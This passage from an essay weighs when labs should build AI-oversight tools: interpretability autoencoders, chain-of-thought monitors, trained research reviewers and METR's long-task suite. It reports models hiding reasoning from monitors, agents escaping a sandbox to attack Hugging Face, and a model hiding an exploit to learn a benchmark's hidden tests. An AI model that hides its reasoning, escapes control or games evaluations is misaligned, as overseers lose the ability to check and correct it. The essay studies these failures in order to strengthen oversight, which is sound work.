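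The basic form of the autoencoder, the labelling procedure and the main quality measures carried over. Steering also remained useful, and often worked better than in comparable ordinary models. Dream's best combined score for concept and fluency in the deepest layer was 0.38, against −0.02 for the ordinary model Qwen-2.5-7B, though Qwen did better in one middle layer. The team still had to train every autoencoder from scratch, so they could reuse the method but not the finished tools. Dream is also a transformer, so this is a smaller change than a new type of network would be.

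Recurrent networks are a more demanding case. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, whereas a recurrent network carries forward a compressed summary of them, called its state. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reports tests of three transformer methods on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV: steering with average activation differences, reading predictions from intermediate layers, and probing for knowledge that a model had been fine-tuned to misreport. The methods mostly worked on these models too. The researchers also adapted steering to act on the recurrent state, which has no exact equivalent in a transformer. *WriteSAE* (2026) presents a version of sparse autoencoders for recurrent state.

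*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports that the features of Mamba, a state space model, align almost completely with those of Pythia, a transformer. The researchers matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature whose activity overlapped with it most. But Pythia's autoencoder had more features than Mamba's, which makes a close match more likely by chance. The paper acknowledges that this may have inflated the result and calls for autoencoders of equal size. It also advises caution with features for document structure and formatting, where the networks differed.

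If the alignment holds up, a lab that moves to a recurrent model would still have to train new autoencoders, because the directions would be different. But it might be able to copy labels from matched features and avoid some of the half-million requests.

Developers can also fit the model to the tool. To interpret images with Gemma's text autoencoders, Kravets and colleagues trained the component that passes images to the language model, adding a penalty whenever the text autoencoder couldn't rebuild the result. This improved the match between the active features' labels and the picture's contents about threefold. The smallest model did slightly worse on standard benchmarks, while a larger one improved on most of them. So a tool built early can influence the design of later models if their developers are willing to accommodate it.

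### Weak methods and outdated ones

A lab may stop using a tool because new models have made it obsolete, or because the tool never worked very well. Running the tool on the model it was built for can distinguish the two cases, because a failure there wouldn't be caused by a change of architecture.

Sparse autoencoders have had trouble even on transformers. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes on the raw activations were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially requests unlike those in the training data. Both methods ran on the same transformers, so architecture can't explain the difference. The team gave research on autoencoders lower priority.

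Later results are mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies. In one benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a direction calculated from raw activations scored 84.5, while one calculated from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In classification, some early advantages shrank when researchers compared autoencoders with stronger alternatives.

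The survey also reports that, in several settings, automated interpretability scores were similar for trained models and for models with randomised weights. A high score on a new architecture therefore doesn't establish that the autoencoder has found the computations the model uses. This weakens some of the evidence, including the interpretability scores in *DLM-Scope*, that the method carries over to new architectures.

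Researchers still work with the tool. Google has since released a second suite, Gemma Scope 2, and Lamsiyah and colleagues still see a role for autoencoders in exploration, where nobody knows in advance what to look for. A probe needs examples of what it should detect, and a reviewer who suspects that an agent's method has had some unexpected side effect has none.

These disappointments were expensive, but they aren't evidence that the tools went out of date, and waiting would not by itself have avoided them. Someone had to build the autoencoders and compare them with probes to discover their weakness. A lab that first tried them when the AI-generated research arrived would have found the same weakness with less time to look for an alternative. The results do favour small trials before large investments, because comparing autoencoders with probes on one model costs far less than building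 a full suite of autoencoders.

### Why monitoring needs written reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor is much less tied to one model. It reads text, so the same monitor can check any model that reasons in a language the monitor can read. The text can show someone checking an agent's research why the agent dropped an experiment or chose a particular metric.

The method works because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that models get past this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back in. If a transformer has 60 layers and each performs one step, a calculation that needs 6,000 steps in sequence forces the model to write about 100 tokens along the way. The text may not fully describe the calculation, but the model can't complete the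 calculation without it.

Some designs loosen that constraint. In a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, the activations pass through one block of layers several times before the model writes each token. If 20 of the 60 layers run four times instead of once, the model can perform 120 steps per token, and the same calculation needs only about 50 written tokens. More repeats reduce the writing further, and if a model could do all its reasoning in internal states, a monitor that reads text could check only the final answer.

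Developers have reasons to adopt these designs. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on it.

When this happens, the lab's monitor still works, but the evidence it needs is gone, and only the model's developer can restore it. OpenAI's researchers knew of the danger. Gizmodo points out that several of them, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

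### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

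OpenAI qualifies these findings, which come largely from evaluations in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. In its other alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be confined mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument about depth, since a model still has to write something when a problem is long enough.

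The same week, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of Astra. Kahn writes that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

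The published evidence doesn't settle whether the new architecture caused the decline. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a change that lets models think for longer before each token of the chain of thought, which may make the chain sparser. That would lower monitorability even when outputs are the same length, because each token would stand for more hidden computation. But an ordinary transformer could also learn to control what it writes and leave out incriminating details. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the reports about the architecture as rumours and questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought.

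OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention looping in its safety overview or its short account of training. OpenAI has an interest in playing down its own design choice. A cleaner test would compare two models trained the same way, one looped and one not. Without such a test, Pachocki's explanation and his critics' are both possible, and both causes may have contributed.

The case for waiting depends partly on why models reveal less. If their architecture is the cause, a lab might reasonably wait until it knows which design developers will adopt, or developers might agree to limit looping. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has called for an industry standard on monitorability because other companies may go further than OpenAI. If more capable models reveal less whatever their design, a lab that waits for the architecture to settle would only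 miss the period when the monitor works best.

That period has already been useful. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

### A monitor as a measuring instrument

A monitor can still be useful when a model's chain of thought becomes less informative, but the runs it doesn't flag are more likely to involve tampering. As a hypothetical example, suppose that an agent tampers with results in 10% of its research runs, and that a monitor flags 90% of those runs and 5% of honest ones. Among the runs it doesn't flag, the share with tampering is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.855), or about 1.2%. If a new model's reasoning reveals less and the monitor catches only 60% of tampering, while still flagging 5% of honest runs, the share rises to 0.04 / (0.04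 + 0.855), or about 4.5%, which is almost four times as high.

The lab would notice nothing unusual, because the monitor would run as before and raise fewer alarms. As with a saturated test, the lab has to remeasure the detection rate for each new model, on fresh runs in which it already knows whether the agent tampered.

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought, and its own monitoring has moved in that direction. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes activation probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models that read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents that can examine a full transcript.

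These layers depend on different things, so one design change is unlikely to disable them all at once. A new model makes the probes obsolete, but OpenAI can retrain them. Hidden reasoning makes the reviewer models less effective, but they can still monitor how the agent uses its tools.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through the expanded system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI knew about the attack when it built the system, so the replay is a weak test of how well the system would catch something new. In a separate incident in September, the monitoring flagged a model that had reached the live internet within 15 minutes. Breaking out of a sandbox is also easier to recognise than a misleading choice of metric in a research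 project.

### The port of mathlib to Lean 4

Mathematicians have already moved a large body of checking infrastructure to an incompatible system. Mathlib is a library of definitions and proofs for Lean, the program that checks answers in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős. Volunteers began building the library in 2017, and it held about a million lines by the time of its move from Lean 3 to Lean 4. Lean 4 couldn't read files written for Lean 3, so the whole library was at risk.

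A program called Mathport produced a first draft by translating each mathlib file into approximate Lean 4, and volunteers then corrected it until Lean accepted every proof. They had to work through the files in order, since most depend on others. The main effort took about eight months, from late 2022 to July 2023, at roughly 125,000 lines a month. Mathlib had taken more than five years to write, so the port took perhaps an eighth of the time, although the library also had more contributors by the end than at the start.

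The ported library soon helped developers build AI systems that write proofs, a use that probably few of its early contributors had planned for. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. If the volunteers had waited for AI provers before starting mathlib, developers would have had far less material for building and checking them.

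The move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 is good evidence that early infrastructure can survive a change in the underlying system, but formal proof is close to the best case. The two versions rest on nearly the same logic, so almost every definition had a clear counterpart. Lean also checked the repaired proofs, so the volunteers knew when one was correct. A wrongly translated definition would usually have made some later proof fail, so someone would have noticed.

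When a lab moves an analysis tool to a new model, it can measure whether an autoencoder reconstructs the new model's activations, but no program can confirm that a feature labelled "deception" still represents deception. The closest substitute for such a program is a collection of cases in which people know what the model did and why, and these are hard to obtain for the behaviour that matters most.

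Even in mathematics, Lean checks only the proof. When people translated the olympiad problems into Lean for AlphaProof, someone had to judge whether each formal statement meant the same as the original. Reviewers of alignment research have to make that kind of judgement far more often, even about experiments that reproduce perfectly.

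## Whether reviewers' expertise carries over to new kinds of research

Volunteers could port mathlib because Lean checked whether each proof was correct. Reviewers have no comparable way to check whether a skill learned on one kind of alignment research still works on another. According to the objection, people who train now may spend years learning to judge research that agents then stop producing. How much of that training would be wasted depends on how much of a reviewer's skill is specific to one kind of research.

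### Parts of a reviewer's skill

Suppose an agent claims that its training method stops a model from flattering people. A reviewer needs some knowledge of current methods, such as what fine-tuning usually does to a model and how large an effect to expect. The reviewer also needs to know how experiments go wrong. For example, the test questions may resemble the training questions, or the model may merely have become curt with everyone. Statistical judgement helps the reviewer decide whether the improvement exceeds the noise after 150 attempts. The reviewer also needs a sense of which questions matter, such as whether flattery in short answers reveals anything about a model that people consult for months.

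If AI agents stopped running fine-tuning experiments and started writing mathematical arguments about how a new architecture must behave, reviewers' knowledge of fine-tuning would lose most of its value. Their knowledge of experimental faults would still be partly useful, because a theorem about honesty, like a test of it, can rely on a definition that leaves out what people care about. Their statistical judgement would still be correct, but they would rarely need it to review proofs. After a smaller change, such as a move to models with hidden reasoning, the research would still be experimental, so their statistical judgement would carry over completely.

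It is harder to predict whether a reviewer's sense of which questions matter will carry over. It could outlast their other expertise, since the aim of the research stays the same. But it can also become misleading, while most outdated technical knowledge just becomes useless. A reviewer who learned to trust the chain of thought might still be reassured by one that shows nothing wrong, even after models have stopped writing down most of their reasoning.

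### How fast technical skills lose value

To measure how quickly employers stop asking for particular skills, Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared about 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019, which listed 15,003 different skills. They called a skill old if at least 1,000 advertisements asked for it in 2007 and it had disappeared or become at most a fifth as common by 2019. They called a skill new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had been absent in 2007 or become 20 times as common.

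In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, compared with less than 20% in fields such as education and law. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Specific software accounted for about a third of the overall change. For example, employers stopped asking for Adobe Flash and started asking for Python.

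These figures suggest that skills go out of date slowly. Advertisements listed nine skills on average, and 16% of computing advertisements had at least one obsolete skill. About 2% of the skills listed in computing advertisements therefore became obsolete in 12 years, if those advertisements also averaged nine skills and each skill was equally likely to become obsolete. The share would be higher if obsolete skills tended to appear together. If skills instead lost 5% of their usefulness each month, the rate used earlier to illustrate the objection, they would keep less than 0.1% of it after 12 years.

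But job advertisements probably understate the change. A skill that became four times less common doesn't count as old, and a skill's name can stay the same while the knowledge it refers to changes. An employer who asked for "machine learning" in 2019 wanted different knowledge than in 2007, since the transformer appeared in between. The advertisements also cover ordinary technical jobs, which change more slowly than research on the newest AI systems.

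Deming and Noray also give a simple model of how learning and obsolescence interact. A worker's earnings in year t of a career are

w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − d)^(t − 1),

where w is the career's pay rate, H is what the worker learned in school, a is what the worker learns in each year on the job, and d is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose H is 1 and d is 10%. A worker who learns nothing on the job is down to 59% of the starting level after five years. One who adds 0.15 a year is at 103%. If reviewers are similar, a lab that trains them and then leaves them idle until the arrival date will lose much of the benefit, but one that keeps them reviewing may lose little.

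The earnings data are consistent with the model. Graduates in computer science and engineering earn about 45% more than graduates in most other subjects early in their careers, but about 33% more by age 50. This advantage shrinks with age in technical jobs but grows among people with these degrees who work in other occupations. Part of a technical education may therefore keep its value outside technical jobs, although people who take these degrees may also differ in ability.

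In the study, people who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were five percentage points more likely to work in a technical occupation at age 24, but no more likely by age 40. In the study's model, fast learners gain most in careers where what they learn accumulates, so they leave the fast-changing ones. A lab might therefore train excellent reviewers and then lose them to work that changes more slowly.

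Deming and Noray's data don't measure judgement. Wages depend on supply, demand and promotion as well as skill, and an engineer who has never used the latest software may still be the best person to explain why a bridge failed. The data are most informative about knowledge of current methods and provide little evidence about the other parts of a reviewer's skill.

### How experts score work near and far from their own

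After a change of paradigm, experienced reviewers would have to assess work that is novel and some distance from what they know. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how both properties affect scores. They ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Random assignment matters because experts normally choose or receive proposals in their own area, and those may be better or worse than the rest.

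Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel proposals. If the research paradigm changed, reviewers' expertise would be further from the new research, which should make them more generous, but the research would also be more novel, which should make them harsher. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

The result doesn't show that specialists judge better. They might be harsher because they notice more faults, or because they hold rivals to a higher standard. Scoring a proposal also differs from judging a finished experiment, where the reviewer can examine data and code. Still, a lab that replaces specialists with outsiders should not compare their raw scores, because higher scores might only reflect more lenient reviewers, not better research. For safety claims, leniency is more dangerous than harshness, since it may help a flawed system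 reach deployment.

Even in a familiar field, reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A lab can reduce random disagreement by averaging several reviewers' judgements, but this won't remove an error that they all share because they trained in the same paradigm.

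### How fields change when a leading scientist dies

Physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. If he was right, experts trained in an old paradigm might be worse than useless as judges of a new one. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared the change in each subfield after the death with the change over the same period in similar subfields whose leading scientist lived (a difference-in-differences design).

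After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and other researchers published more. In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase among non-collaborators at 8.6% on average. The new contributors were mostly researchers from other fields, not established rivals. They drew on different literature and wrote a disproportionate share of the papers that later became highly cited.

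This gives Planck some support, but it doesn't show that the eminent scientists judged new work badly. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that they had used control over funding or journals to keep outsiders away. The prospect of challenging a famous figure seems to have been enough to deter people. The study also covers ordinary progress within biomedicine, not a change of paradigm. Azoulay and colleagues note that the few tests of whether established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices have found little evidence that they do.

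The findings about newcomers are more relevant to training reviewers than the findings about deaths. The newcomers had learned their skills elsewhere and still produced influential work in the subfield, so some expertise must carry over between neighbouring fields. But they had chosen to enter the subfield, presumably because they expected their skills to fit, and their influence was measured by citations, which don't show whether the work was correct. A lab should also avoid relying on a few famous reviewers, because researchers with a different approach may never submit their work.

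### Authors who reviewed an agent's attempt at their own question

Kirgis and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from AI research. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One, the Personas paper, was about whether researchers can split a model's personality into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other, the TabPFN paper, was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

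The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of model usage and additional money for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the conference's form. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, but reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

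The third column below is an interpretation, based on the full reviews, of what knowledge each criticism required. The reviewers did not sort their comments this way.

| Paper | Fault the author found | Knowledge needed | Did the agent's own final review raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | General: the measure is circular | Yes |
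| Personas | It tested five hand-picked traits, and the results did not extend to ten | General: the choice of cases is biased | Yes, the hand-picking |
| Personas | Its training texts were probably too weak to produce the harmful behaviour it looked for | Specialist: this behaviour is hard to produce | In part |
| TabPFN | It tried a few signals without success and concluded that none could work | General: the conclusion doesn't follow | Yes |
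| TabPFN | The detector it recommended largely repeated published methods | Specialist: the earlier literature | In part |
| TabPFN | It rewrote a competing method instead of running the public code | Mixed: the comparison may be unfair, and the code exists | Yes |

General knowledge was enough to find several of the most serious faults. A psychologist who had never trained a language model could have noticed the circular measure. Specialist knowledge helped more with judging originality and explaining why an experiment had failed. It also led the reviewers to see some value in the work. The TabPFN reviewer knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, and so found the individual results plausible but not the general conclusion. The Personas reviewer recognised one surprising result, that a model could pick up the style of a misaligned model without its harmful behaviour.

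The AI reviews found many of the same faults but did not rank them as the authors did. They listed the damaging criticisms among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The reviews were also more generous, and most recommended a weak rejection. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. On this evidence, people contributed most by recognising which faults were fatal, which is part of the sense of what matters.

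This evidence is thin, though. The study used only two papers, both so poor that almost any competent reviewer might have rejected them. Because the AI reviewers saw no good papers, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers can distinguish good papers from bad or would reject everything. The human reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. One remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of the original. No specialist from another field reviewed the same papers, so the study doesn't measure how much the human reviewers' specialist knowledge added.

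It also tested the reviewers under unusually favourable conditions, since they had spent months on the same question the agent was trying to answer. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start choosing their own questions, and when that happens there may be nobody with that advantage.

### What experts expected the agents to get wrong

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, to predict what would happen. These predictions indicate how well people can anticipate an agent's errors, which reviewers need to do to know where to look.

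The collaborators were right about the overall result. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and seven named creativity and judgement as the most likely cause of failure. Ten correctly expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, whereas the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug. Seven of eleven expected selective reporting, such as trying analyses until one looked significant, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant evidence of this in the code and logs. The agents started with appealing claims and abandoned them when small experiments failed.

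A reviewer who has learned to look for exaggerated positive findings might therefore miss a negative finding reached too early. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline, and then argued in a paper that no such approach could work. This kind of error could be dangerous in alignment research, where a negative result such as "we looked for signs of scheming and found none" might persuade a developer to deploy a system.

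Someone who read only the finished paper would miss other odd behaviour. The agents running Opus 4.8 left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, that agent used its whole budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left before the deadline. Yet both models ran experiments that were too small and failed to produce an original contribution. Knowledge of weak experimental design therefore applied to both models, although what reviewers learn about one model's habits may go out of date at the next release.

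### Additive and multiplicative models of expertise

Whether training a reviewer is worthwhile depends partly on how the reviewer's remaining skill combines with the agents' work. The two models in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* can be written with h for what people contribute and m for what AI systems contribute. Progress is h + m in the additive model, where an extra unit of human skill adds one unit of progress, and h × m in the multiplicative model, where it adds m units.

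In the multiplicative model, even heavily decayed skills can be valuable. If a reviewer loses 80% of a skill while the agents become ten times as productive, the remaining 20% adds twice as much as the full skill did at the start. This is a strong reason to have skilled reviewers at the arrival date, but it supports training them early only if people can't learn the skill quickly when the time comes. Otherwise, reviewers could be trained just before that date and contribute ten times as much as they would have at the start.

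The replies to the post question whether human judgement will be the bottleneck. One commenter expects that people will not need to act like the supervisors of graduate students for long, if at all, and would rather work on monitoring, formal verification and debate between AI systems, which could help with every research problem at once. Another answers that measuring how much such methods reduce the risk requires a better scientific understanding of it, which people have to do research to gain. If the first commenter is right, it matters less whether reviewers' skills last. The second commenter's argument supports getting research experience to learn how to evaluate methods, but not necessarily to prepare for reviewing thousands of papers.

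Another reply is that competence can be negative, in which case an AI system multiplies a person's mistakes. This is the main danger if agents make errors unlike human ones. Suppose agents produce 100 results, of which 80 are sound. Each sound result that a reviewer accepts is worth 1, and each flawed one costs 10. A reviewer who accepts all the sound results and catches 90% of the flawed ones lets two through, for a total value of 60. If the flaws are unfamiliar and the reviewer catches only half, ten get through and the total is −20. With 1,000 results, the totals would be 600 and −200. The reviewer has to catch more than 60% of the flawed results for the total to be positive, and producing more results helps only above that rate.

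Reviewers found mostly familiar flaws in the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, such as hasty generalisation and circular measures, which suggests that experience with human research is still useful. But any strange errors the reviewers missed would not appear in their reviews, so the study can't show that such errors are rare.

Volume also limits how much of their skill reviewers can use. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model reviewers who check some claims properly and judge the rest by proxies such as benchmark gains or technical-looking prose. If claims need Λ times as much checking as reviewers can provide, and Λ is greater than 1, the share they can check is q = 1/Λ. The correlation between a paper's score and its true quality is then

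ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r),

where r is the variance of the proxies' errors divided by the variance in true quality. If reviewers can check a quarter of the claims and r is 1, the correlation is 0.80. A new kind of research would probably make familiar proxies less reliable, and if r rose to 4, the correlation would be 0.55. The formula treats every score as a blend of checking and guessing. If reviewers instead check a quarter of the papers fully and the rest not at all, (1 − q)² becomes 1 − q, and the correlations fall to 0.76 and 0.50.

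This argument is theoretical and not backed by data, but it identifies a reviewer skill that is likely to decay quickly. Experienced reviewers save time by recognising what good work in their field usually looks like. After a paradigm change, they would have to check more work in full, just when agents were leaving them less time for each result.

### Training that might last

The best subjects for early training are statistics and practice at finding general faults, such as circular measures, biased samples, unfair comparisons and overstated conclusions. These faults can occur in any experimental research, and the researchers who reviewed the two papers by Opus 4.8 pointed to likely examples of each. Training in specific methods can wait until it is clearer what agents will produce. Reviewers can start practising with agents' logs and papers now, but they will need to refresh that practice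 with each new generation of models.

Alignment researchers also seem to have done little independent checking, so it deserves practice. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. Reviewers could gain experience by rebuilding other people's experiments from today's research, and that experience is not specific to a paradigm.

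It is less clear how to train people to recognise a fatal flaw. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the authors did this better than the AI reviewers, but they may have learned it from months of work on the same question. If so, the most valuable skill is also among the most specialised, and a general course would not teach it. Trainees might learn it better by doing their own research in several areas than by reading about many, but none of these studies tests that.

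Reviewers' skills can also carry over to new research but no longer be needed. AI reviewers already find many general faults, so people may have trained for the part of the job that they can delegate first. They would still need enough of that skill to judge whether an AI reviewer is reliable, especially if it shares the blind spots of the agents it reviews.

The evidence for this order of priorities is indirect. Deming and Noray show that demand for specific technical skills changes, and Kirgis and colleagues show that general knowledge could expose serious faults in two bad papers. The claim that general skills will survive a real change of paradigm in alignment research remains conjecture. A lab could test this claim on a small scale now by planting errors in two kinds of research, such as fine-tuning experiments and mathematical arguments. It would train one group of reviewers on the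 first kind only, then compare how many errors that group and an untrained group catch in the second.

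## How long the infrastructure takes to build

A lab that waits to build these tools has to know how late it can start and still have them ready. Few projects publish how long their tests took to build. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is the best-documented case because it has revised its main set of tasks twice and given dates for most of the steps.

### METR's suite of long tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so METR has to measure people as well as agents.

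To make a human baseline, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The baseline is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in four hours and another in nine, it is √(4 × 9), or six hours.

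Failed attempts don't enter the mean, but they still use up experts' time. If METR wanted three successful attempts at a 40-hour task and half of all attempts failed, one baseline would take six attempts, or 240 hours of skilled work. That would cost $36,000 at $150 an hour, the rate Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid their human researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The six people could work at the same time, so the work might take little more than a week once METR had found them.

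Where METR lacks reliable measured times for a task, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. This matters most for long tasks, which cost the most to time and are now used to measure strong agents. METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite in January, raising the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The added tasks had been left out of the original study and later passed METR's quality checks, so the expansion drew partly on existing work.

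Version 1.1 reached its limit quickly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already called the suite "nearly saturated" and said METR would have to design longer tasks. On 8 May, 99 days after the release, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to an agent's success rate at different task lengths and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, too few harder ones remain for METR to locate that point.

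A different problem, which longer tasks alone wouldn't fix, appeared in June. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested in its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

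On 6 October, the latest entry in METR's update log was still the one from May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next major update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

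About nine months passed between METR's call for longer tasks and its publication of results on them. This is a rough estimate of the lead time, since METR may have begun earlier and was also doing other work. But METR already had experience, software and contractors, so a lab starting from nothing would probably take longer.

A new test suite has to allow for the progress models make while it is being built. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/3.6), or about 5.7, in nine months. If a suite takes nine months to build, its tasks would need to be about six times as long as those models can do at the start, just to match what models can do at release.

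Very long tasks make the problem worse because a person has to spend the full time on them. If models start at 40-hour tasks and the trend continues, they will succeed half the time on a task of h hours after 3.6 × log₂(h/40) months. For a task that takes a person a month (160 hours), that is about seven months, which leaves plenty of time to measure a baseline. For a two-year task (4,000 hours), it is 24 months, so models would reach that success rate just as the first person finished. The trend may not hold for that long, but the example shows why METR will have to rely on estimates for very long tasks or find another way to measure difficulty.

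Waiting can also make human measurements harder to collect. METR had been running a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Its progress report says the method is now unreliable, partly because some developers expected AI to speed up certain work and so left that work out or declined to take part. Others now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define. A lab that wants to measure how people check research without AI may find it easier now than in two years.

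### Rubrics, reviewers and trusted organisations

Many tests also need a grading rubric, which gives instructions for scoring answers that have no single correct form. Chen and colleagues used rubrics with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model generates a scenario and exchanges messages with the model being tested, and a judge model scores the conversation. Their rubric for harmful requests runs from 1 to 10. A clear refusal gets 1, partial help gets 5 to 7, and concrete instructions get 8 or more.

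Someone could write a rubric like this in a day, but checking whether the judge applies it as people would takes longer. Suppose the judge agrees with human scorers 90% of the time, and a lab wants to know this rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The lab would need about 138 scored conversations, or (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.05)². If two people each spend 15 minutes on every conversation, that is about 70 hours of work, so a few weeks is a reasonable guess for a simple rubric. A rubric for judging whether an experiment supports a claim about scheming would take longer, because the scorers might not agree with one another.

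Reviewers take years to train. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people they considered experienced. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, with an average of 2.5 years, and had written a paper on one of the problems in the study. These figures describe the people available rather than the minimum training time, and a scientist from a neighbouring field might learn faster. But they don't suggest that a lab could train such people in a few months.

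An organisation that holds a confidential test has to earn the trust of developers and the public. METR built its own evaluation software, Vivaria, in 2023, and in January 2026 moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. A newcomer can start with Inspect and avoid a long wait for software, but agreements and procedures may still take a long time. For open models, METR has to find a hosting company that keeps no copy of its private tasks. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol required a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. Between December and February, METR also explained publicly how it protects confidential information and helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum.

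These cases support only rough estimates:

| Component | Case | Estimated lead time | What AI labour can't easily shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written problems | FrontierMath Tier 4, at several weeks per problem | Months for a full set | Finding experts and good ideas |
| Human baseline | METR's timed attempts | The length of the task, plus recruitment | The attempt itself |
| Suite of longer tasks | METR, February to November 2026 | About nine months | Baselines and quality checks |
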